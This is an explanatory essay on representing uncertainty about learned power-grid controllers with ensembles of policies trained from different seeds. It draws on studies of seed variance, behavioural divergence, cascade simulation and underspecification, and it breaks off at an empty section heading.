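# Representing Uncertainty About a Learned Controller with an Ensemble of Policies

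## What is uncertain about a learned controller

A learned controller is software that operates equipment by a rule it acquired in training, usually a neural network, rather than a rule an engineer wrote. Researchers have built such controllers for power grids and are working on similar ones for railways and air traffic. People who assess the risk of large failures in these networks rely heavily on computer simulation, and a simulation of a grid with a learned controller has to include some version of that controller. The modeller can use either one fixed controller or a probability distribution over the controllers that training could have produced. In practice, using a distribution means training several controllers and running the simulation with each. Whether that extra work makes sense depends on what the modeller does not know.

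### A controller for a simulated grid

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the substations that supply towns and factories. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats and sags. A line's loading, ρ, is its flow divided by this limit. When a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload some of them. Operators have two main remedies. They can switch lines in or out and rearrange the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing, or they can redispatch, which means paying to have some generators produce more and others less.

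van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, survey attempts to give these decisions to software. Most of that work uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. Grid2Op moves forward in steps of five minutes. At each step the agent (the usual word for the learning software) receives the state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the output of every generator, and returns an action. By default it may switch one line and reconfigure one substation per step. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends if any load or generator loses its connection.

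An agent's policy, π, is the function that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can give either a single action for each state or a probability π(a|s) for every possible action, in which case the agent samples from those probabilities. In nearly all recent work, the policy is a neural network whose numerical weights determine its behaviour.

Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the simulator and receives a number called the reward after each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, rewards the agent for each step the grid survives and for spare capacity on the lines, and deducts the cost of redispatch and energy losses. In imitation learning, the network instead learns to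 copy a demonstrator, which may be a person or a slow search program. An agent that came second in one of RTE's 2020 competitions combined the two methods. A search program found good actions by trying them in simulation, a network learned to copy its choices, and reinforcement learning then improved that network.

Training is random in several ways. The weights usually start at random values, the agent tries random actions to discover what works, and the simulator often supplies scenarios in random order. The training seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Changing it produces a different network, even with the same code and data. An evaluation seed fixes the scenarios used to test a finished network and has no effect on the network. Papers show both kinds of variation as error bars, and they are easy to confuse. Marchesini and colleagues ran each training method five times,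 so their bands show how far separately trained networks differ. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) put error bars on how often their agent takes each action, but those come from testing one agent on several batches of starting conditions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained their agent on a narrow range of conditions: a standard test grid with 118 buses (connection points), one week of load and generation curves, and initial losses of two to four lines. If six lines were lost under another season's demand, the grid would be in an off-distribution state, meaning one unlike those used in training. The controller would still return an action, but its training would not have tested whether that action is sensible. Cascades tend to produce such states because every outage takes the grid further from normal operation.

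### Cascades and how a simulation counts them

A cascade is a sequence of outages in which earlier ones weaken the grid and help cause later ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of Ecuador, where on 19 June 2024 the failure of one line, Milagro–Zhoray, set off a cascade that left about 18 million people without power for around three hours.

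The simulation that Zhou and colleagues use shows where a controller acts in such a chain. The program picks a moment from the load and generation records and draws a set of initial outages. If the grid has split into islands, the program balances generation and load in each one. It then computes the power flows, and the controller either disconnects one line or does nothing. Disconnecting a healthy line can block the path along which outages would spread. The program recomputes the flows and trips each overloaded line with probability 2(ρ − 1), where ρ is the line's flow divided by its limit. A line at 120% of its limit trips with probability 0.4, and a line at 150% or more trips for certain. The loop repeats until no line is overloaded or the program fails to solve the power-flow equations, which counts as a system failure.

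Each pass through this loop produces at most one cascade. To estimate the probability of a cascade larger than a chosen size, the modeller runs the loop N times with fresh random draws, counts the K runs that exceed that size, and computes K/N. If the true probability is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 cascades with and without their agent on the 118-bus grid. The agent clearly reduced the number of lines lost but only slightly reduced the amount of load shed, since load shedding counted for little in its reward. So a controller's benefit can depend a good deal on whether cascade size is measured in lines or customers.

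Meng and colleagues trained an agent to adjust generator output through a series of shocks, then tested it for 1,000 more episodes. On a 14-bus grid, it met their conditions for a win in 95.5% of the test episodes, so its failure rate was 4.5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points by the formula above. This standard error accounts for chance variation among the test episodes but not for variation between training runs, because the test used only one trained model per grid.

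### Two kinds of uncertainty

Write C for the size of the cascade in a given event and c for the size that worries the modeller. The cascade probability of a policy is

p(π) = P(C > c | π).

With π fixed, the remaining randomness in this expression is aleatory uncertainty. It includes weather, demand, equipment faults, and whether the line at 120% trips. If the policy picks actions at random, that randomness is also aleatory. More simulation runs give a more precise estimate of p(π) but do not reduce the aleatory uncertainty.

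Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about which policy the controller has. The modeller expresses it as a policy distribution q(π), a probability distribution over the policies the deployed controller might have. A policy ensemble is a finite set of trained policies, called its members, that the modeller treats as samples from q. The average of p(π) over q is the overall probability of a cascade in one event, and the variance of p(π) over q is the between-policy variance.

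A made-up example shows why the average alone is not enough. Suppose ten policies are equally plausible. If all ten have p(π) = 0.02, the average is 0.02. If nine have p(π) = 0.001 and one has 0.191, the average is still 0.02, so the risk in a single storm is the same. Over a hundred independent storms with the same controller, the expected number of cascades is also the same, at two. But the chance of at least one cascade is 87% in the first case and only 19% in the second, where one policy accounts for nearly all the risk. A test that could recognise that policy would remove most of the danger. Such a test would not help in the first case, because all ten policies are equally risky.

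Whether uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that the next state of their grid is random given the last one only because the state description omits some of what the power-flow solver needs. A workable convention is to treat whatever varies randomly from event to event as aleatory, and uncertainty about the policy as epistemic, since the policy stays the same across events. The simulator's assumptions, such as the 2(ρ − 1) rule, are also uncertain, but between-policy variance does not capture that uncertainty if every ensemble member runs in the same simulator.

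### What the modeller knows about the network

If the modeller has the trained network, they can run it to compute its action or action probabilities in any state, including strange states where they may not know beforehand how it behaves. The policy distribution is then a single point, and the ensemble needs only one member. Retrained copies are still useful as a diagnostic. Where they disagree, training probably did not determine the action, and the installed network deserves a closer look. However, their disagreement is not an error bar on the installed network's p(π).

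The network may be only part of the policy π. Many grid agents combine it with hand-written rules. Some do nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold, and some try the network's top-ranked actions in a quick simulation before choosing one. A modeller who has the network's weights but not these rules does not have the full policy. The rules can matter as much as the learning. Agents that Marchesini and colleagues trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, kept the 14-bus grid running for 74% of a simulated month on average. Adding a rule to stay idle while every line was below 95% of its limit raised the average to 99%.

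When a vendor keeps the network private, the controller still has one definite policy, but the vendor can compute its actions and the modeller cannot. The ensemble then represents the modeller's guesses about that policy, which have to cover the algorithm, the training data, the reward and the list of permitted actions as well as the seed. These details can be hard to get even without commercial secrecy. Van der Sar and colleagues found no paper by any of the winners of RTE's 2021 competition. The agents they could describe varied widely. One team's agent chose among 208 actions and another's among 2,000, and a third-placed entry in 2022 used no learning at all. A modeller who varies only the seed leaves out the uncertainty about everything else. The modeller also assumes that the vendor installed a typical network, although a sensible vendor might train twenty and install the best. Records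 of what the controller did in past events can be used to narrow the guesses with Bayes' rule.

Finally, the controller may not exist yet, or its owner may retrain it before the event the modeller cares about. The modeller then wants the spread of policies that the training procedure could produce, as a forecast of the policy that will result. If the procedure is settled and only the seed is undecided, members trained with different seeds are random draws from the policy distribution. It seems better to keep the seed separate from the weather, though both are arguably ordinary chance, because the policy trained from one seed stays in service through every storm until the next retraining. More often the procedure is undecided too, and the ensemble should include retraining variants, which are policies trained with a deliberate change such as newer data or different reward weights.

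These cases are easy to confuse. Suppose a company trains five networks, estimates their cascade probabilities in simulation as 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12, and installs the second. The risk from the installed network is 0.02, give or take simulation error. The 0.12 belongs to a network that was not installed. The spread across the five represents uncertainty about the installed controller only for someone who doesn't know which network it is, and only if the company didn't choose it for its test results.

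### How far learned grid controllers have got

*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) judged the field to be mainly at the proof-of-concept stage and described its aim as giving recommendations to human operators. Benchmark results from 2025 fit that judgement. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms with training capped at 48 hours, and the best agent ran the 14-bus grid for almost the whole month. On grids of 36 and 118 buses, no reported average reached 30% of the month. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, and the benchmark's designers call it only a first step. A successor, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), splits control among several agents, again in simulation.

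Trials in 2026 put the agent in an advisory role. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents a European project whose partners include RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT. The project's software shows operators suggestions that they can adopt, and humans remain accountable. The partners planned to integrate the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April. In September, Jendrian (2026) offered a live demonstration of agents that propose switching after a fault, using a benchmark model of an extra-high-voltage grid. There are smaller-scale exceptions to this advisory role. Learned controllers have tuned gas turbines and cooled data centres, and a grid company in the Chinese province of Jiangsu connected a prototype for voltage control to its control-centre software.

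Day to day, utilities mostly use AI for tasks other than controlling the grid. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that they apply it to demand forecasting and to setting maintenance priorities, and that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. The tools that EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute in the United States, showed in March include language-model assistants that answer questions about alarms and set up planning studies but do not operate the grid.

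A modeller who asks today about the cascade risk of a transmission grid under learned switching is usually asking about a controller that nobody has trained yet. As long as the agent only advises, the policy that acts on the grid also includes the operator, who may reject the advice.

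## How much policies vary between training runs

Before a controller is trained, the modeller has to forecast the network that training will produce. The simplest forecast varies only the training seed, so its spread depends on how much runs with otherwise identical settings can differ. Experiments on image classifiers, video games and simulated robots suggest that such runs often earn similar scores while choosing quite different actions. In a few studies the seed hardly mattered, and very little of the evidence comes from infrastructure.

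### Why identical settings give different networks

Training adjusts a network's weights in a very large number of small steps, and each step depends on the current weights, so a small early difference changes every later step. That difference can come from the random choices that the seed fixes or from the hardware. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the last digits of the result.

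Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources separately. They trained a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, 100 times for each source while holding the others fixed. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. Changing only the order of the data gave 10.6%, and letting only the graphics library vary gave 10.5%. Changing everything at once also gave 10.7%.

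To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, they then altered one weight by a single bit, the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. Networks that started this close together still disagreed on 10.6% of the images after training. In one pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate, but they still classified some images differently.

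The effect requires at least one hidden layer, since linear models with a one-bit difference ended up with identical predictions. It is also smaller on easy tasks. Classifiers of handwritten digits, which were 99% accurate, disagreed on 0.56% of images when every source varied and on 0.30% after a one-bit change. The main result suggests that varying both the initial weights and the data order in an ensemble adds little over varying one of them, because either one produces the full spread. It also means that a recorded seed may not be enough to recreate a network, because the seed does not control variation from the graphics library. Summers and Dinneen could switch that variation off, but training then ran about 15% slower.

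Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because an agent's current policy determines which states it visits, and those states supply the data for the next update. A classifier is trained on the same photographs whatever its weights are. Suppose two grid agents start out alike, but one happens to split a certain substation early in training and gets through an afternoon peak. It will then split that substation more often, collect more experience of the grid in that configuration and become better at running it, while the other agent becomes good at something else. The random actions that agents try while exploring determine which path a run takes. Ordinary imitation learning has no such loop, because the demonstrations exist before training begins.

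### What scores reveal about seeds

Researchers first noticed differences between training runs in the scores. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages differed significantly in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Later papers on reproducibility regularly cite the experiment as a warning against reporting only a few runs.

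All ten runs came from the same procedure, so the two groups had the same underlying distribution and a statistically significant difference between them is a false positive. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of those splits will show large differences. The experiment does show that the average of five runs can be a poor description of what an algorithm produces. An ensemble of five grid controllers can have the same problem.

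How much the seed matters depends on the algorithm and the task. For TRPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, Henderson and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 2,854 to 3,076 for the mean return (the total reward in an episode). For another algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah, the interval was 3,664 to 6,574. Results also varied with the code used. Three published implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, averaged about 1,940, 830 and 210 on HalfCheetah. Knowing which algorithm a vendor used to train its controller therefore narrows the possibilities less than one might expect.

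A spread in scores can also come from a single policy. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, with ten seeds per algorithm and game, then had each agent play its game 100 times. In one case, all ten agents had much the same wide distribution of scores. If each agent had been tested on only a few plays, this chance variation could have been mistaken for an effect of the seed.

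In two of their other cases, the pooled scores had two peaks, but for different reasons. On Space Invaders, some seeds had produced better agents than others. On Q\*bert, each agent trained with an algorithm called A2C sometimes scored high and sometimes low, and the agents seldom achieved the average score of 2,425. In the terms used for cascades, the Space Invaders spread is epistemic, since learning which network is installed would remove most of it, while the Q\*bert spread is aleatory. Only repeated tests of each trained network can distinguish the two kinds of spread.

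### Comparing actions

Scores are an indirect measure of whether two policies behave alike. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the actions themselves. They define the variability of a training algorithm as

V = E[ D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) ],

where πᵢ and πⱼ are policies from two independent runs and D measures how different their action probabilities are in state s. The expectation runs over pairs of runs and over the states that policies trained this way typically visit. To estimate V, they train ten policies, let each one act, pool the states that all ten reach, compare every pair of policies in every pooled state and take the average.

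For D they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

The KL divergence between two policies' action distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the two orders are averaged. For a single control setting, such as the torque on one joint, if both policies draw from bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). A value of 1 means that the means are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a value of 100 means about 14.

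Hussing and colleagues applied this measure to 18 simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, reaching for a target and walking. They trained two standard algorithms with ten seeds per task and two million simulation steps per run. Both algorithms earned high returns, but the divergence between runs was very large. In one running task, they started three trained policies from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

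V averages over states that the policies visit in normal operation, so policies with a low V may still differ in off-distribution states, which matters for cascades. V also gives every visited state equal weight, whether or not the action there is important.

### A training method that makes runs agree

The same authors also propose a way to reduce the divergence. It builds on the Boltzmann policy, which many algorithms use to turn learned values into actions. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). When α, called the temperature, is low, the policy picks the action with the highest estimate almost every time. Raising α evens out the probabilities until all actions are almost equally likely.

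Temperature affects how much two policies agree even when their learned values stay the same, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one run learns values of 10.0 for opening a line and 9.9 for waiting, and a second run learns the reverse. With a temperature of α = 0.01, the first policy opens the line almost every time and the second almost never, which gives a KL divergence of about 10. With α = 0.1, they open it with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the divergence falls to 0.46. With α = 1, the probabilities are about 0.52 and 0.48, and the divergence is 0.005.

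Hussing and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let δ(s) be the largest difference between the two runs' Q-values over all actions in state s. If both runs use the same temperature α(s), and it is at least δ(s)/κ for some chosen number κ, then the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. The proof is short. For any action a, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

[Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)]/α(s) + log(Z₂/Z₁),

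where Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to one. The first term is at most δ(s)/α(s), which is at most κ. Each exponential in Z₂ is at most exp(δ(s)/α(s)) times its counterpart in Z₁, so the second term is at most κ as well. The divergence is an average of this logarithm and cannot exceed 2κ. In the made-up case with α = 0.1, κ equals 1 and the bound is 2, well above the actual 0.46.

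The bound assumes a finite set of actions and a temperature shared by both runs. Setting that temperature requires the Q-values of both runs, but each run has only its own. The practical method, Q-value expectile disagreement (QED), instead uses the disagreement between two Q-networks, called critics, which many algorithms already train within a single run. QED samples eight actions from the current policy, measures how far the critics differ on each, takes a value towards the upper end of those differences and sets the temperature in proportion to it, within limits. The temperature therefore falls as the critics come to agree. This substitute seems reasonable because, across the 18 tasks, early disagreement between the critics accounted for about 77% of the variation in how much the Q-values differed between seeds. However, the test robots have continuous actions and each run sets its own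 temperature, so the 2κ guarantee does not cover them and the case for QED there is experimental.

In the experiments, QED cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting the returns stayed comparable. Pushing the divergence to its lowest level, around 1, reduced returns by roughly 5% with MAD-SAC, an algorithm that trains its critics partly on data from a learned model of the robot, and by more than 10% with the more common SAC. Learning was also slower, because the policy keeps exploring until its critics agree. The trade-off between performance and agreement was sharper for robots with more joints. The variation in returns between seeds fell by up to half with MAD-SAC, but not with SAC, because a few SAC runs became unstable and failed to learn.

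Fixing the temperature at a high value is simpler and also made runs more alike, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7% below QED's. A high temperature makes the policy try actions for which it has little data, and the critics can badly overestimate the value of those actions. Hussing and colleagues show this in a toy problem where the training data cover only one of two good actions. With a temperature of α = 0.1 the policy settles on the good action in the data, but with α = 0.15 it drifts towards actions that the critic wrongly rates highly and ends up choosing neither good action.

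A cascade model's uncertainty may not shrink when QED makes policies agree. In the made-up case with α = 1, the two policies agree because each opens the line with a probability close to one half. The uncertainty about whether the line opens is as large as before, but it now comes from the policy's own random draws instead of the choice of network, so a modeller would count it as aleatory. If the operator then always took each network's top-ranked action, the two controllers would again do opposite things. The robot results were better, because the distance between the actions that different policies took also dropped a good deal, so their typical actions had moved closer together. A grid company that wants a predictable controller might accept a 5% loss of return for that, but a modeller cannot assume that a vendor has accepted that loss. Even runs that agree closely may all be wrong in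 the same way.

### Equal returns with unequal risks

An average return doesn't show how a policy's results are distributed. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate this with a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while another makes a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer the second policy.

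Their experiments include two methods with similar average returns but very different consistency. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with random disturbances to its actions, policies trained with an algorithm called TD3 averaged a return of about 5,000, and policies from a method that also rewards consistency averaged about 4,800. The typical deviation of a run from the policy's median return was 108 for TD3 and 0.55 for the other method. Each policy ran 256 times, so these figures measure variation between runs of the same trained policy, not differences between training seeds. Policies trained from different seeds can also have the same average return but very different distributions around it.

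This matters because p(π), the cascade probability under a policy, depends on the bad tail of the distribution. Grid benchmarks commonly score an agent by the average share of a month that it keeps the grid running. Suppose two trained policies both score 95%. One loses the grid near the end of every month, so its probability of a collapse in a given month is 1. The other survives 19 months out of 20 and loses the grid at the very start of the remaining one, so its probability is 0.05.

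For a cascade study, the best measure is the frequency of failures, or the standard deviation if that frequency isn't available. Flageat and colleagues instead recommend the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the runs' distances from the median return. They chose it because a few outliers barely affect it, but in a cascade study the outliers are the events of interest. The egg-burning robot does very well on more than half of all mornings, so its median absolute deviation would be close to zero and it would look very reliable.

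Flageat and colleagues extend the argument from returns to behaviour, since a robot can complete the same task in different ways. The classifiers described earlier are perhaps the clearest example of similar performance with different behaviour across seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point, but any two of them disagreed on more than a tenth of the images.

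### Studies in which the seed hardly mattered

Some experiments found very little variation. *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training. It compared four algorithms on two maze tasks and two object-handling tasks, with 64 combinations of settings and five seeds for each. The variance of the success rate between seeds averaged between 0.0012 and 0.0056, depending on the algorithm and task, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Some of this variation must come from chance among the test episodes, so the effect of the seed itself was smaller.

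Two features of the design probably helped keep the figure low. The five seeds in the final phase of training all started from one partly trained network, so they differed only in which examples the program drew and which goals it attached to them. The average also covers settings that worked badly, including learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 10,000, and when all five seeds fail, their variance is zero. For two of the four algorithms, more successful settings were often more variable. The result is good evidence that continuing to train one network on fixed data can be repeatable, but weaker evidence about agents that start from scratch and collect their own data.

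Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of the seed on a physical robot arm that learned from a person's demonstrations to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. For two of the four kinds of policy, Cowling found no clear effect. With π0.5, a large model pretrained on data from many robots, one seed succeeded in 98 of 150 attempts (65%) and another in 32 of 50 (64%). With ACT, a smaller network trained from scratch, three seeds each succeeded in 27 or 28 of 50 attempts and the fourth in 19, which is weak evidence of a difference.

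These tests could detect only large effects. Most trained networks had ten attempts each, and when Cowling tested the same network twice, the two counts differed by two successes on average. Two sets of ten attempts have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The tests could easily have missed a seed effect of 10 or 20 percentage points, which would be enormous for a cascade probability.

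The other two kinds of policy did vary widely between seeds. After training on 50 demonstrations, four seeds of SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 attempts out of ten. With 100 demonstrations, one seed of a method called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of ten attempts and another in none, and the second failed all ten again when Cowling repeated the test. Training runs can therefore differ even when they use the same data and start from a pretrained model.

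SmolVLA's seeds differed mainly in whether the arm started to move at all. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts, but their success rates once started were statistically indistinguishable. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the person moved, and Cowling suggests that randomness in training determined how strongly each network learned to stay still. Something similar could happen to a grid controller that learns from operators' records, since operators leave the grid alone most of the time. Controllers trained from two seeds might then choose equally good remedies but wait different lengths of time before using them, and a late remedy can be useless in a fast cascade.

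### Grid controllers and traffic signals

Hardly any of this evidence measures a cascade probability. Of the grid studies described earlier, only the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues varied the training seed, and its main score is survival time.

Published summaries can also leave the source of a spread unclear. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn et al., 2025) mentions an earlier comparison in which PPO had "smaller variance" than SAC on a grid task, but does not specify whether the variance was over training runs or test episodes. In the paper's own test environment, an evaluation seed controls plenty of randomness that is unrelated to training. The 14-bus grid comes with 1,004 load and generation scenarios of 28 days each, and a simulated opponent can disconnect one of four lines at random for four hours at a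 time.

Simulators used to train traffic signal controllers typically have their own random seed for vehicle arrivals and driver behaviour. An average over ten seeds may therefore come from ten trained controllers or from one controller tested in ten simulation runs, and the reader has to check which.

Grid controllers also differ from walking robots in ways that probably reduce the spread between seeds. The agents that de Mol and colleagues trained follow the idling rule described earlier, with the threshold at 95% of a line's limit, so policies from all seeds behave identically below that threshold. Between 3 and 6 a.m., another rule returns the grid to its original layout if a quick simulation predicts that every line will stay below 90%. Differences that two policies create during the day therefore often disappear overnight.

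Agents that pass the threshold can still differ a lot. After de Mol and colleagues removed duplicates, the 14-bus grid had 178 possible switching actions and about 390 billion possible layouts. They also tried a shorter list of 73 actions, which avoids an automatic blackout after the loss of any one line and allows about 330,000 layouts. Their reward depends only on how far each line is below its limit. Many layouts probably score almost equally well, and if so, the seed may determine which one an agent learns to use.

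A modeller who applies V to such a controller should adjust it for these features. Suppose the threshold is passed in 2% of time steps, and two policies choose different actions in half of those. They then disagree in only 1% of all time steps and look almost identical, even though the 2% includes nearly every moment at which the controller could stop or worsen a cascade. It makes more sense to calculate disagreement only over states in which the agent is free to act. The modeller should also adjust for duplicate actions. A substation in this simulator has two busbars, the conductors that its lines connect to, and swapping everything from one to the other changes the name of the layout but not the flow of power, so two policies that choose mirror-image layouts should not count as disagreeing.

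Reporting results for only a few seeds is easier to excuse when the experiments use physical equipment. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, spent more than 800 robot hours on their study of a robot arm. They used one seed for the main experiments and tried two more only for the agents that mattered most to their conclusions. Such comparisons are much easier to run on simulated grids. At failure rates like the one Meng and colleagues found on their 14-bus grid, 1,000 test episodes per network are enough to distinguish a difference of about two percentage points between two seeds from chance. Training nine more networks and giving each the same test would have produced a direct but rough estimate of the between-policy variance on that grid.

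## Policies that agree on familiar states and diverge on new ones

A test of 1,000 simulated episodes compares trained networks only in the states those episodes contain. If the episodes use the same load curves as the training data, ten networks can earn the same score and still respond differently when six power lines fail at once. Researchers have found this pattern in image classifiers, a simulated taxi and agents in small mazes, but there is much less evidence from power grids.

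### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the training seed determine which one it returns, because neither the data nor the objective distinguishes between them. The models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

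The paper's simplest example involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. Transmission of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does transmission of 0.7 a day with two infectious days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the standard epidemic equations predict that infections peak at 30% of the population with ten infectious days and under 5% with two. The forecast a fitting program returns depends on its starting value of D.

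D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times with different seeds. On ordinary photographs the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Changing the brightness instead raised the standard deviation only to 0.3 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones, nor did its accuracy on one type of damage reliably predict its accuracy on another.

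The drop in average accuracy and the growth in spread are separate problems. Sometimes a wrong cue predicts the labels in the training data, as when doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions and a classifier learns to look for the ink. Every training run then tends to have the same defect, and a shared defect causes no disagreement among the members of an ensemble. Underspecification makes the runs differ, so an ensemble can reveal it through disagreement.

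Networks that agree on familiar inputs can diverge on new ones that look very similar. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers from different seeds, stopping each once it passed 99.4% accuracy. For each of 100 test images, they used a verification program to try to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the classification. At one level of change, the program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. The program had five minutes per image, so some of the low success rates may come from networks that were hard to analyse rather than fragile.

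Another branch of the literature uses the term Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines two models as belonging to the same set if their results differ by less than a chosen threshold on every measure the developer chooses. If the developer of a grid controller measures performance only in normal operation, the set can include policies that do almost anything in an emergency.

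### A taxi with extra jobs

Gross, Betten and Spieker studied underspecification in a controller small enough to analyse exactly (*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2025). The controller drives a simulated taxi that must pick up and deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. After each job, a new passenger appears at random at one of four places. They used a program called Storm to calculate an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed.

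They compared the networks with probabilistic model checking, which calculates a policy's behaviour instead of sampling it. The program starts in the taxi's initial state, looks up the network's action there, and lists every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a Markov chain containing every state the taxi can reach under the policy and the probabilities of moving between them. The program uses the chain to calculate the exact probability of completing five jobs. If two policies have the same chain, they behave identically in every state that either can reach.

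Of the 100 policies, 82 had identical chains and completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 fell into nine groups that were less reliable, and some of them never finished.

Sampling could not have established that the 82 were identical. Suppose two policies differ only in a state that comes up in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing that state. At 95% confidence, 1,000 successes in a row only rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Success rates also cannot show whether two taxis took the same route. Model checking follows every possible sequence of passengers, so it has no sampling error, but it needs a complete model with a manageable number of states. The full taxi model has 72,064 states. The 14-bus grid described earlier has about 390 billion layouts before counting variations in load and generation, so studies of grid controllers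 generally have to rely on sampling.

Gross and colleagues next took five of the 82 policies and gave them more jobs. They chose policies that took the same actions on the five-job task but relied to different degrees on inputs such as fuel and position. The table gives the probability that each policy completes all its jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
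| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, two policies always fail, one always succeeds and two fall in between. The number of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs, and the training records probably contained no decisions with five or more jobs already done. If so, training did not determine which actions the policies take in those states, and the actions varied with the random seed. The optimal policy still completes ten jobs every time, so the longer task is possible and the failures are due to the learned policies.

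At nine and ten jobs, all five policies always fail. Their results agree where they perform worst, so a modeller who took agreement as a sign of reliability would be wrong. However, the policies do not all make the same mistakes. Gross and colleagues calculated what the taxi could achieve if, in each state, it could take any action that at least one of the five would choose. With the best choices, it would complete ten jobs every time. But nobody would know in advance which policy to follow in each state, and the taxi never completes eight jobs when it follows a simple majority vote of the five.

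The experiment shows that a large spread is possible, but it is a poor guide to how large the spread typically is. Gross and colleagues picked the five policies for their internal differences, so the average success rate of 0.42 at seven jobs is not an estimate for all 82 policies, and any variance calculated from these figures is only an illustration.

### Mazes and colour channels

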